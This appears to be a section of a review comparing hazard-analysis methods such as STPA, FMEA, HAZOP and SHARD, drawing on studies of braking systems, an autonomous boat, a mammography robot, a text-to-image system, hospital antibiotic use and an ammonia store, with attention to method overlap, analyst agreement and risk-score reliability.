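STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, with 30 distinct hazards in all. The paper's diagram shows 13 found by both methods, nine only by STPA and eight only by FMEA. Its row-by-row matching gives a different split, with 11 found by both, 11 only by STPA and eight only by FMEA. Two of the STPA hazards each matched two FMEA entries, so 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA entries. Counted by rows, the two methods shared 11 of the 30 hazards, or 37%.

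Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type and reported percentages. Converted back into numbers of hazards, they look like this (a hazard can have more than one type):

| Type of hazard | STPA only (11) | Both (11) | FMEA only (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Interaction between components | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| System as a whole | 2 | 2 | 2 |
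| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper concludes that FMEA found more component failures and slightly more system hazards. But each method found six component failures and two system hazards that the other missed. The percentages differ only because one total is eight and the other is 11. The results support STPA's reputation for finding bad interactions, but only by a margin of two hazards.

Three of the hazards that only STPA found involve the car braking unnecessarily because of a false signal, which is the invented car's second hazard. The closest FMEA entry was a system that keeps running when it should stop. Only FMEA listed an attacker who imitates a sensor or software that fails to hand braking back to the driver. Beer gave the failed handover a risk priority number of 80, tied for the highest in the analysis.

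Some of the hazards counted as unique to one method may have been found by both. STPA has an entry for wrong input from the object detection system, and FMEA has one for "erroneous radar and camera", but these were counted as different hazards. So were a missing signal from the brake controller (STPA) and a brake controller that fails to activate the brakes (FMEA). If both pairs describe the same hazard, the overlap rises to 13 out of 28, or 46%. Sulaman did the matching and Beer reviewed it, adding one match, so nobody independent of the two analyses judged which hazards were the same.

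STPA gave more detail about causes than FMEA. Its table lists roughly 75 causes, while FMEA has one short entry for each failure mode. Nearly 30 of the STPA entries are lost or delayed signals, repeated for one hazard after another. The repetition is a useful reminder to consider delay each time, but the high count makes the analysis look deeper than it is.

Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results and complemented each other, since neither found all 30 hazards. This result contradicts Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find.

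### Studies that found larger differences

Earlier comparisons favoured STPA much more strongly. According to Sulaman and colleagues, Ishimatsu and others compared STPA with the fault trees that engineers had used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft. The researchers found all the causes in the fault trees with STPA, as well as others, including some in the software and the system's design. Fleming and others applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and derived 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analysis documents.

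Leveson and Thomas co-authored both studies. One reason Sulaman and colleagues gave for doing their own comparison was that the people who had compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had also helped to develop STPA.

Comparing a fresh analysis with an official document also gives the fresh analysis an advantage. The team that wrote the document stopped when it had met its project's requirements, and it can't add anything now. The 19 extra requirements are still worth having, especially in air traffic control, but they don't show what a second FMEA or HAZOP team would have added with the same time.

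### Four methods on an emergency brake

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) compares four methods for automatic emergency braking. One of them, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), traces how normal variation in several functions can combine. In the invented car, the detector might be a little slow at dusk, the controller under heavy load and the brakes in the cold. Each delay is within its normal range, but together they could make the car stop too late.

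The study judged the methods by criteria for whether people would accept and use a technology. These criteria help a company choose a method, but a method that engineers accept may still miss hazards. Sun and Li discuss the advantages of all four methods and whether they could be combined.

### A container carrier and a boat

*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compares STPA with HAZOP on a planned fleet of driverless container carriers. The carriers would share a port's roads with lorries, manually driven machines and people on foot. Three researchers did the STPA, led by the only one of them who had used it before, and two others did the HAZOP. The teams agreed on the system's boundaries together, so they exchanged some ideas at the start. The two analyses took similar amounts of time.

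HAZOP and STPA led to mostly similar scenarios. Many of the hazards concerned commands that came late or in the wrong order, which HAZOP's guide words cover about as well as STPA's four types of unsafe action. Heikkilä and colleagues compared the methods qualitatively and published no counts, so "mostly similar" could still mean there were several differences.

The researchers did find one difference in principle. Analysts using HAZOP look for deviations from a design they assume is safe, while those using STPA can also question a design that works as intended, such as the ten-frame rule in the invented car. But STPA required a much better understanding of the method, and the researchers found the control structure very difficult to draw without a detailed description of the system.

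For Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, the system was Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. People still operated it remotely at the time. The researchers tried three methods that cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents:

- FMVEA, which adds security threats to FMEA, took 55 hours.
- STPA with its security extension, STPA-Sec, took 105 hours, apparently including 23 on finding mitigations.
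- CHASSIS, which applies HAZOP guide words to diagrams of how people use or misuse a system, took 82.5 hours.

Torkildson and colleagues write that STPA and CHASSIS help analysts identify more hazards than FMVEA, but they give no counts. In their examples, FMVEA mostly found single failures, such as a lost connection. STPA found that an operator might launch the boat while other ships were leaving the dock, and CHASSIS found that an operator might skip the safety procedures while feedback was delayed.

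The two analyses differed in scope, which is a more basic problem for the comparison than the missing counts. The FMVEA concentrated on the boat's embedded computer, so it would cover little about traffic at the dock. The STPA covered control of the vessel's position, speed and course, as well as access to its systems. The researchers acknowledge that the different inputs make direct comparison difficult.

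They also thought none of the three methods would be enough for a boat with a high capacity for learning, which would need continuous verification as it learned.

### A brake that learns from rewards

Qi and colleagues studied a braking system whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good results. The controller is a neural network that estimates the future reward of each possible braking command, and the system picks the command with the highest estimate.

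Before analysing the brake, Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers, chosen from 144 candidates. In 17 of them, the researchers had modified STPA or combined it with another technique. All 31 produced safety requirements, four also produced test cases and another four proposed new system architectures. Qi and colleagues wanted to know how effective STPA was for machine-learning systems. They did not record how many hazards each analysis found, so the survey is better evidence of STPA's flexibility than of its effectiveness.

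For DeepSTPA, their own version with the added training loops and network layers, they give five examples of unsafe control actions:

| Part of the control structure | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Preparing the simulation | The developer writes an incomplete reward function |
| Training | The developer chooses a wrong setting for the training |
| Whole braking component | It does not send the correct command |
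| Layer that extracts features | Its filters are too large or move in steps that are too large, so it loses information |
| Output of the network | The estimated reward differs from the true one |

An ordinary STPA of the brake in operation would easily find the missing command. The incomplete reward function is the most valuable addition. If a developer penalises collisions but not needless braking, the car could learn to brake at shadows. An engineer can check the reward function for this omission before training starts.

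The two entries from inside the network are less convincing. A learned estimate will almost always differ somewhat from the true value, so the last entry describes a normal property of the network rather than an action. The proposed remedies are general advice on training, such as more varied data and a better balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones. One remedy is to replay past experience, but the training the researchers describe already includes a replay buffer. None of the remedies limits how late the car may brake.

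Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with the STPA from Sun and Li's study, which covers a minimal brake with sensors, a controller and actuators. They rated STPA as identifying hazards "partially" at "low" cost, and DeepSTPA as identifying them "comprehensively" at "high" cost. They did not count the hazards, but reasoned that a method that models more control actions can find more unsafe ones.

That is true almost by definition, since a larger diagram gives the analyst more arrows to examine. It doesn't show that DeepSTPA is better than careful use of ordinary STPA. STPA's fourth step already requires the analyst to ask why the component sends the wrong command, so the analyst could trace the error to the reward function without a new method. A team that used Torc's FMEA of the training process could do the same.

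### A robot that supports patients during X-rays

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold the patients themselves because of the radiation. Thermal cameras track the patient's posture, and force sensors help control how firmly the arms support the patient.

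The researchers call the robot "embodied AI" but do not say which parts are learned. The most likely part is the software that estimates posture, because the analysis lists misclassification as a cause of error.

They first mapped the procedure with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts then applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems. For each step, they asked what would happen if it did not occur, occurred when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or used a wrong value.

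The appendix tables list 77 such deviations, 33 of which the team rated as high hazards. A separate STPA covered only the actions of radiographers and patients. It found 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of them rated high, and seven common user errors, such as trusting the automation too much.

These totals don't show which method is better, because the researchers deliberately gave the methods different tasks. The findings still overlap. SHARD lists an X-ray that begins before the patient and the arms are stable, and STPA lists a radiographer who triggers the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture is stable. The remedy for both is to block the exposure until the posture is stable.

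The requirements show better what each method contributed:

| Requirements | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined after the analysis | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only STPA led to a requirement that the robot show when an automated decision, such as its estimate of the patient's posture, is still provisional. This is a sensible precaution for a learned component, because a radiographer can't tell that an estimate is unstable if the display presents it as final.

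Stefanakos and colleagues report that many hazards came from bad timing and misunderstandings rather than component failures. This is plausible, but their methods were more likely to find such hazards. They restricted the STPA to human actions, and two of SHARD's five guide words are "early" and "late". Neither table links a posture error to the data used to build the software. The causes they list for wrong estimates are poor lighting, blocked views or calibration, which could also affect a conventional sensor. To ask whether the data included enough people in wheelchairs, an analyst would need something like DeepSTPA's training loop or an FMEA of the training process.

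### The studies side by side

| Study | System | Machine learning | Analysts | Counts | Unique findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulaman and colleagues | Forward collision avoidance | None described | One for each method | STPA 22, FMEA 21; 30 distinct | STPA 11, FMEA 8 |
| Sun and Li | Automatic emergency brake | None described | Study by three researchers | Methods judged on acceptance | Advantages discussed for all four methods |
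| Heikkilä and colleagues | Driverless container carriers | None described | STPA 3, HAZOP 2 | None published | STPA can question the intended design |
| Torkildson and colleagues | Remotely operated model boat | None described | Study by four researchers | Hours only | Examples for each method |
| Qi and colleagues | Emergency brake | Yes, reinforcement learning | DeepSTPA by its developers; STPA taken from Sun and Li | Five example unsafe control actions | DeepSTPA adds training and network layers |
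| Stefanakos and colleagues | Mammography robot | Probably, in estimating posture | Mixed team for SHARD; STPA team not specified | SHARD 77 deviations; STPA 35 unsafe control actions and 7 common errors | Requirements: SHARD 13, STPA 7, both 7 |

### Testing the claim that STPA finds more

The time spent on each method explains some of the differences in results. Results were similar for the collision avoidance system and the container carriers, where the methods took about the same time. STPA appeared to do better on the boat, where it took nearly twice as long as FMVEA, and in the Stuttgart student experiment, where it took almost a quarter longer than FMEA. Four studies are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone who claims that STPA finds more should report how long each method took.

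The order of the analyses also matters, because analysts know the system better by the time they apply the later methods. Torkildson and colleagues tried FMVEA on their boat first, then STPA, and CHASSIS last, which gave STPA an advantage over FMVEA, and CHASSIS an advantage over STPA. Using separate analysts avoids this problem, but they may differ in skill. Beer's much longer experience, for example, could have helped FMEA perform as well as STPA.

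Which method appears to find more problems can depend on what is counted. In the STPA of the collision avoidance system, Sulaman examined 14 commands and signals. The table marks 41 ways these could go wrong, which Sulaman grouped into 22 hazards. Comparing the 41 with FMEA's 21 failure modes would favour STPA, while using the 14 would favour FMEA. Even comparing the 22 hazards with the 21 failure modes is not quite like for like, because some of the STPA hazards are broader than the FMEA entries they match.

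Comparisons are also harder to interpret when developers judge their own method. They choose the system, decide when two entries are the same and usually know their own method better than its rival. Qi and colleagues also chose the words "partially" and "comprehensively". Even acting in good faith, an expert in STPA may do a better STPA than FMEA, and readers can't separate the method's contribution from the expert's. It would help if outsiders did both analyses and another person matched the entries without knowing which method produced them.

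STPA's defenders can reasonably reply that studies by its developers may show what skilled analysts can do with the method, while a newcomer's first attempt mainly shows that it takes practice. Sulaman and colleagues also deliberately chose a simple system with little human involvement, which gave STPA few chances to find the human errors and interactions it was designed to find. On the mammography robot, where people and machine constantly depend on each other, STPA contributed seven requirements that SHARD had not, despite its narrower scope.

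Defenders of STPA could add that finding one hazard in a system that works as designed may be more useful than finding several familiar component failures, because ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. This is the best argument for using STPA on learned components, which can cause harm without a fault. It is a stronger argument for adding STPA to an FMEA or HAZOP than for replacing them. A team that had used only STPA on the collision avoidance system would not have listed the failed handover to the driver.

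## FMEA and STPA applied to a text-to-image system

Most of the systems compared so far control physical equipment. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) compared FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image system, which generates pictures from a written description, or prompt. They wanted to know whether methods designed for physical accidents would also find social harms, and they didn't alter either method.

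To gather information for the analysis, the researchers held workshops with 15 artists from six countries who used text-to-image models in their work, and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models. They also used published documents, especially a description of how Google filtered the training data for its model Parti. Normally, a company's own engineers would supply the knowledge for such an analysis.

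The analysts derived six losses for the STPA from the workshops and interviews: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. These are what artists and developers stand to lose. The list omits privacy and dignity, although the paper gives nonconsensual sexual images as a possible result of poor filtering. The STPA links harmful training content only to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation, so the analysis hardly considers the person shown in such an image. The analysts had not consulted the people whom the images might show.

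### Three parts of the system

Rismani and colleagues analysed three parts of the system separately, once with each method:

- **Data filtering.** The training data are images with captions. Six filters remove sensitive records, non-English text, adult images, text associated with adult content, captions that don't match their images, and text that is mostly numbers.
- **Integration.** In the public product, one filter checks the prompt, the model generates 16 images, and another filter checks the images.
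- **Use.** A filmmaker uses the product to make a storyboard for a client.

| Part | FMEA covered | Failure modes | STPA covered | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | All six filters | 22 | Four of six control actions | 22 |
| Integration | Three functions | 14 | Six control actions | 16 |
| Use | Three of seven steps | 11 | Three control actions | 9 |
| Total | | 47 | | 47 |

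The researchers judged that 12 of the 22 failure modes in data filtering had clear social or ethical implications. The other 10 concerned image quality or how well the images matched the text.

### A filter that removes new English words

In the FMEA, the analyst considered whether each filter could fail completely, work only partly, remove too much or do something unintended. One unintended effect listed was that the non-English filter might remove English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. For example, if the filter misclassifies a hairstyle's recent slang name as foreign, it drops the captions that contain the name, and the model never learns what the hairstyle looks like. New words often come from marginalised groups, and artists from those groups would find the product less useful.

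The STPA identified the same problem in a different way. Its hazards included a training dataset without diverse representation, and its control actions included the product team's design of new filters. The analysts asked when a new filter could lead to that hazard, and again identified the filter that removes new English words. The STPA entry is about the team that designs the filter, rather than the filter itself as in the FMEA.

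Either entry should lead an engineer to run the filter on captions with recent slang and count how many it rejects. The paper reports no such test, so the problem is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Requirements that arrive too late

Only the STPA found that the responsible machine-learning team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. The analyst linked this delay to all three hazards in data filtering: poor image and caption pairs, harmful content and a lack of diversity.

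A later account of the same analysis, in the supplement to *From Silos to Systems*, adds a cause. Rismani and colleagues describe a responsible machine-learning team with too many reviews to do at once, while the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. A rule that training can't start until the requirements arrive might solve this, but better filtering software wouldn't.

The FMEA came closer to this finding than the comparison suggests. One of its rows describes sensitive data that nobody filters because there is no requirement to do so. The FMEA didn't cover late requirements because its list of steps began with the first filter. If the list had begun with "agree on the requirements", the analyst would probably have asked what happens when they are late. Torc's FMEA of the training process, for example, begins earlier, with the request for data.

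STPA still deserves some credit, because an analyst can't draw its control structure without asking who decides what, whereas the FMEA could start from a list of filters with no people in it. The integration diagram also showed that the product team, which adjusts the model, never sees the results of the filter on the finished images. That team could keep releasing models that produce unsafe images without learning how often the filter blocks those images.

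### What the FMEA scores did to the ranking

FMEA also ranked its findings, using scoring scales from the car industry. The published rows for the sensitive-data filter are a real example of the problem with multiplying scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody filters out sensitive data | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| The filter misses some sensitive data | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
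| The filter also removes harmless data, leaving too little | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

Ranking the partial failure first makes sense because it is likely and harder to notice. But the ranking also puts a dataset that is too small above one full of personal information, which is hard to defend when the researchers gave the second problem the highest possible severity.

### Why equal totals don't mean equal performance

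The tie at 47 largely reflects how much the analyst covered. FMEA found 11 failure modes in the filmmaker's work, where the analyst covered three of the seven steps. At the same rate, all seven would have given about 26, raising FMEA's total to 62. STPA found 22 unsafe control actions in four of the six control actions for data filtering. Covering all six at that rate would have raised its total to 58. Rismani and colleagues describe several of the lists as non-exhaustive and call the exercise a proof of concept, so they don't present the totals as a score.

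One lead analyst did all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three co-authors commented on drafts. The slang problem may appear in both lists because each method leads to it, or because the analyst already had it in mind. The paper doesn't give the order of the analyses.

Nobody has published a match between the two lists either, so pooled recall and overlap can't be calculated. The paper gives a total of "50+" hazards and failures, far below the 94 entries in the table. If the total were exactly 50 after merging duplicates, the two methods would have shared 44 findings, an overlap of 88%. Such a high overlap would be surprising and hard to reconcile with the paper's emphasis on what only STPA revealed, so the "50+" figure is probably imprecise.

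Outsiders can't do the matching because the tables print only nine of the failure modes and 19 of the unsafe control actions. The appendix is supposed to give full lists for STPA, but under data filtering it repeats the eight entries for integration. Its list for the filmmaker is complete but refers to a fourth hazard that the paper never defines. The entry about a video that spreads misinformation is linked only to this fourth hazard, although the third hazard is a video that spreads false and harmful information.

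The researchers also compared each finding with the literature and media reports to judge whether it was new. Findings about how a company works are more likely to count as new by this test because, as they note, companies usually keep such problems confidential. Late requirements may be new to the literature on text-to-image models, but would surprise few of the practitioners in Rismani and colleagues' earlier interviews. The judgements also don't seem entirely consistent. The paper cites existing literature on products that work worse for some groups when it discusses integration, but counts the failure to depict some cultural concepts as new when it discusses use.

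The case shows that one person with some training in both methods, but without details of the model, could find specific and mostly sensible problems in a generative system. This answers part of the objection that such systems are too opaque for hazard analysis. The researchers made the task manageable by choosing a specific use, a filmmaker's storyboard, and leaving out the model's architecture.

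### PHASE, a version of STPA for AI

The guideline in *From Silos to Systems* is called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). It grew out of three STPA case studies, one of which reuses the text-to-image analysis.

| System | Type of model | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies | Linear regression | Data 9, model development 12, clinical use 12 |
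| Automatic insulin doses for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning | Pump in operation 17; no counts for model design or patient care |
| Storyboards | Text-to-image | Data 22, integration 16, use 9 |

Doctors were not yet using either medical system. The sepsis model ran in the background at a Dutch hospital without influencing treatment, and the insulin system, from Canada, was still at the research stage.

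Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that STPA's steps needed only modest changes. They expanded the losses to cover poor performance and social harms, such as lost privacy or injustice, as well as injury and damage, and they recommend using published lists of harms to identify losses. They sorted unsafe control actions into malfunctions, bad design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication. The last step, finding loss scenarios, needed the least reinterpretation.

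The system boundary was harder to define because developers don't directly control what a model learns. PHASE therefore concentrates on the work around the model. By contrast, DeepSTPA, which Qi and colleagues tried on a braking system controlled by a learned model, includes the network's layers in its diagram.

The control structure also depends on how people use the system. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, it is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to use it, it becomes a control action, and the warning system moves above the doctor in the diagram. The published list follows the second arrangement and includes missing, false, late and excessive alarms as unsafe control actions. Under the first, the list would be shorter for the same software, because those four would be left out and an analyst would have to find them as causes of a doctor's mistake.

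In the insulin case, the choice of system boundary affected which risks the analysis found. Clinical trials often leave out minorities and people with several illnesses, and developers hoped that a learning system could adjust doses for them. The analysis of the pump in operation found no unsafe control actions directly related to social or ethical risks. Only the analysis of the model's design identified such a risk, in a loss scenario where the training simulation left out under-represented patients. A manufacturer that analysed only the finished pump might miss the risk that these patients get the wrong dose.

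PHASE illustrates its steps with COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In the example, a judge enters incorrect information because they don't understand what information the software requires, and the software gives no warning about the quality of the data. These causes are worth considering, but in practice probation or court staff usually enter the data and the judge receives the score, so a beginner who copied the diagram would analyze the wrong person's errors.

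### Whether anyone has tested PHASE

The supplement concludes from the text-to-image comparison that STPA is a more structured way to find sources of harm than FMEA, and that it also covers how a company organises its work. The 2023 paper was more even-handed, finding FMEA especially thorough on processes and STPA better at drawing attention to interactions. It suggested that people who know a component well could do the FMEA, while people with a view of the whole system did the STPA, preferably starting earlier. The late requirements support the point about organisation, but two lists from a single analyst are weak evidence that STPA is more structured than FMEA.

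PHASE is meant for people with no training in system safety, but its lead author, who has experience with STPA, led all three case studies. Four graduate students piloted an early draft, and the researchers also taught PHASE in a course and at workshops. They write that the pilot helped validate the guideline, but they don't report how many hazards the students found, how long they took or how good their analyses were.

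The researchers also acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves little room for joint decisions or informal influence. They warn that someone could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design, and that PHASE still takes expertise and time.

No independent test of PHASE seems to have followed. Barrett and colleagues used the original STPA steps to study loss of control over AI, so their results provide little evidence about PHASE. Mylius recommends that AI companies try STPA on one threat model, with one or two people, to learn its benefits and drawbacks. He expects someone who already works in system safety to learn the method within a few weeks, which suggests that simpler wording alone won't prepare a newcomer.

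A fair trial would give some machine-learning developers PHASE and others the ordinary STPA handbook, then have someone compare their lists without knowing which group wrote each one. The handbook group matters because the students in Stuttgart managed an STPA after two hours of training, without a special version for their field.

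## Whether different analysts find the same hazards

If two teams apply the same method to the same system and find different hazards, a company's list of hazards depends on which team did the analysis. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) tested this in English hospitals by having two teams carry out the same FMEA in parallel. The teams analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, rather than a machine-learning system. Both drugs can damage the kidneys or hearing, so staff have to monitor their levels in the patient's blood.

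Each of the two teams had seven volunteers. Both worked under the same hospital policies, had the same two facilitators and met four times for 90 minutes. They received the first and last steps of the process and filled in the rest themselves.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2 microbiology consultants, 2 pharmacists, nurse, risk manager, laboratory manager | Respiratory consultant, 4 pharmacists, 2 nurses | |
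| Main steps in the process | 8 | 10 | Mostly similar |
| Failure modes | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Highest risk priority number | 168 | 576 | |

The teams drew much the same process but found different ways it could fail. For example, team 2's flowchart includes a check of the patient's kidneys before the first dose. Skipping that check was one of team 1's five highest-scoring failures, but it is not among the 17 failures that both teams found.

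Shebl reports 17% agreement between the two teams, which is the 17 failure modes they shared divided by the 100 entries on both lists. This slightly understates the overlap, because two identical lists of 50 would score only 50%. The teams shared about 20% of the distinct failure modes. Each team found about 60% of them, so a team can find more than half of the pooled failure modes and still have little in common with another team.

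Some of the matches are generous. For example, one pairs a doctor who doesn't check the available laboratory results with a doctor who never sends a sample to the laboratory.

### Agreeing on a hazard but not on its score

The two teams gave none of the shared failures the same risk priority number. Team 2's numbers for these failures added up to 4,518, nearly four times team 1's total of 1,165. Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection scores exaggerates the gap between the teams, since a team that scores each about 1.6 times as high gets a risk priority number about four times as high.

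The two teams put the 17 shared failures in only roughly the same order. Their published scores have a rank correlation of about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A constant gap between the teams' scores would do little harm if the order were the same.

The two teams' top-five lists had no failure in common, partly because the teams ranked the same failures differently. Three of the ten failures on those lists were on both teams' full lists. One was giving a dose at the wrong time, which team 2 scored at 576 and team 1 at 100.

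A fixed threshold makes the problem worse. A hospital that acted on every failure scoring 168 or more would act on three of team 1's failures and 34 of team 2's. If it raised the threshold to 200, it would act on none of team 1's.

The same small disagreement over a score can also change one failure's risk priority number more than another's. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives an example of two failures that both have a risk priority number of 192, one from 3 × 8 × 8 and the other from 8 × 3 × 8, where the first score is severity. One more point for severity raises the first number to 256 but the second only to 216.

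Scores vary within teams too. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found considerable differences between team members' scores, and showed that how those scores are combined can change the priorities. They suggest scoring by consensus, because members then have to explain and resolve their differences. That is sensible, but both hospital teams had scored by consensus and their scores still differed widely.

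### When two descriptions count as one hazard

All of these overlap figures depend on someone deciding which entries are the same. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) describe this step in unusual detail in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*. They studied a London service whose pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, started from the same diagram of the work. One group used HFMEA, a healthcare version of FMEA, for six hours including lunch and found 72 risks. The other spent two hours on SWIFT, a form of brainstorming with "what if" questions, and found 61. Because the groups also differed in method and time, the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from the people.

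Two researchers then independently judged which risks on the two lists were the same. They often disagreed, and their first judgements had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They added a category for partial matches and discussed the remaining differences until they agreed.

| SWIFT group | HFMEA group | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody identifies the need for a physical examination | Nobody considers a physical examination | Match |
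| Patient doesn't know about the invitation | Two entries for an invitation that doesn't reach the patient, one labelled "hospital to community" and the other "community invite" | One risk matches two |
| Staff don't know the patient needs transport | Staff don't know about special physical or mental requirements | Partial match |
| Appointment missing from the administration system | No equivalent | No match |

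The overlap in what the groups found is about 14% if partial matches are ignored, 21% if they count as half and 28% if they count in full, so the choice of rule alone can double the result.

At least one matching decision looks too strict. The HFMEA group gave its highest risk rating to the lack of any way to edit incorrect information in the patient's record, and Potts and colleagues found no match for it. But one of the SWIFT group's three most important risks was a wrong blood-test result that staff cannot change once they have entered it. They matched only the wrong entry, not the inability to change it. An edit function would fix both groups' problems, so it seems reasonable to count them as one hazard.

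A useful general test of whether two analysts have found the same hazard is whether the same repair would remove both hazards. The test doesn't depend on wording, and a broad entry matches several narrow ones only if a single measure covers them all. It works poorly for vague repairs such as "train the staff", which would match almost any hazard in a hospital.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

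Analysts can also use the same words for different hazards, as a European project called ASSURANCE found. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, pipelines, and unloading points for ships and lorries. All the teams had the same documents and could visit the site once. They chose their own methods, which included HAZOP, checklists and diagrams resembling fault trees.

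The seven teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. This is better agreement than in the hospitals, though the task was also easier, since the events were large releases of one toxic substance from a limited number of tanks and pipes. The teams' own reports are unpublished, so outsiders can't calculate how much their results overlapped.

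Lauridsen and colleagues note in a footnote that the agreement concerned the accidents that matter most to the calculated risk. They call it misleading to apply the finding to accident prevention. The methods differed greatly in their ability to identify hazards and ways to prevent them.

The teams disagreed far more about likelihood. Six of them estimated how often a set of standard accidents would happen, while the seventh counted the independent failures each accident would require. After the first round, the project fixed some shared assumptions, such as the length of pipe and the number of deliveries, and the six teams calculated again. These are the ratios between the highest and lowest estimates for four of the accidents:

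| Accident | First round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| A lorry's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A lorry's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes arose because the teams were analysing different things. For the main feed pipe, one team considered 10 metres and another considered 1,000. Even if they had agreed on the failure rate per metre, their reported frequencies would have differed by a factor of 100.

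One team divided the unloading-arm accident into four causes, including a lorry that moves while still connected. It found general failure data only for mechanical rupture of the arm and had to guess the rest, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Without that team, the ratio would be 40. But its estimate isn't necessarily the worst, because a team that leaves out a cause for lack of data in effect sets that cause's frequency to zero. The teams' estimates of likelihood differed partly because they included different causes.

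The figures in the project's report show that the ratio for the lorry's tank grew between the rounds, because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold. The report nevertheless describes the arm as the only exception to a general narrowing of the ratios to roughly 10 to 100.

The six teams agreed more on how to rank the accidents by likelihood than on the numbers. In the first round, they nearly agreed on which accidents were most likely, and all six ranked the rupture of a lorry's tank as the least likely. This level of agreement is enough to decide which accidents to look at first, but not to decide how close to the plant people may live.

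The teams used the same title, "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, for different accidents, so a researcher matching their lists by title would have recorded perfect agreement. Some teams assumed that the entire contents escaped at once, others that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof failed. Their estimates of how far ammonia would spread at a concentration lethal to 1% of people ranged from 250 metres to almost 4.8 kilometres.

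An earlier European benchmark, from 1988 to 1990, also used an ammonia installation. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the company Technica planned to analyse the site twice with the same software package, once quickly with the default settings and once with more manual effort. Comparing two such analyses can show how much the result changes when only the effort differs.

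### Why the teams differed

Expertise probably explains part of the difference between the hospital teams. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists put two pharmacy reviews in its flowchart. But two teams are too few to separate the effect of a profession from the effect of the particular people.

A consultant who read team 1's finished analysis pointed out that it had missed how often staff don't record when they took the blood sample and when they gave the dose, which makes the drug level hard to interpret. In the consultant's experience, this was the most common failing. Team 2 had put inaccurate results in its top five and named the unrecorded sampling time as the cause.

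The choice of system boundary affects which hazards analysts list. In the warfarin study, the diagram covered only the work that the service controlled. Earlier investigations had found some of the most serious risks where patients moved between the service and other organisations, such as their GP's practice, but both groups largely left these out. Giving two teams the same diagram makes them more likely to list the same hazards and to miss the same ones.

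In each hospital study, the same people led both groups, so facilitation explains little of the disagreement. In the warfarin study they led the SWIFT session first, so anything they carried over into the HFMEA session would have made the lists more similar. Companies that give each team its own facilitator may see larger differences.

### STPA and learned systems

In Hulme and colleagues' study, when the same people repeated an STPA analysis, their results were only weakly to moderately consistent. Different analysts are unlikely to agree with each other more closely than each agrees with their own earlier work. The Stuttgart experiment provides no evidence on agreement between analysts, because only one group of students used each method on each system.

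The analyses of machine-learning systems by Rismani and colleagues and by OpenAI don't measure agreement between analysts either, because a single analyst or team did each one. A second team would have to analyse one of the same systems with the same method before anyone could calculate how much the two sets of hazards overlap.

That overlap could well be lower than the hospital teams' 20%. The hospital teams knew where their process began and ended, and many of their members worked with it. Two teams analysing the invented car would first have to decide whether the collection of training images is part of the system. A team that left it out would have no obvious place to list the shortage of night-time images. The teams' estimates of how often the detector misses a pedestrian would also depend on which streets they assumed, just as the ammonia teams' estimates depended on the length of pipe.

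### Unreliable method or useful second opinion

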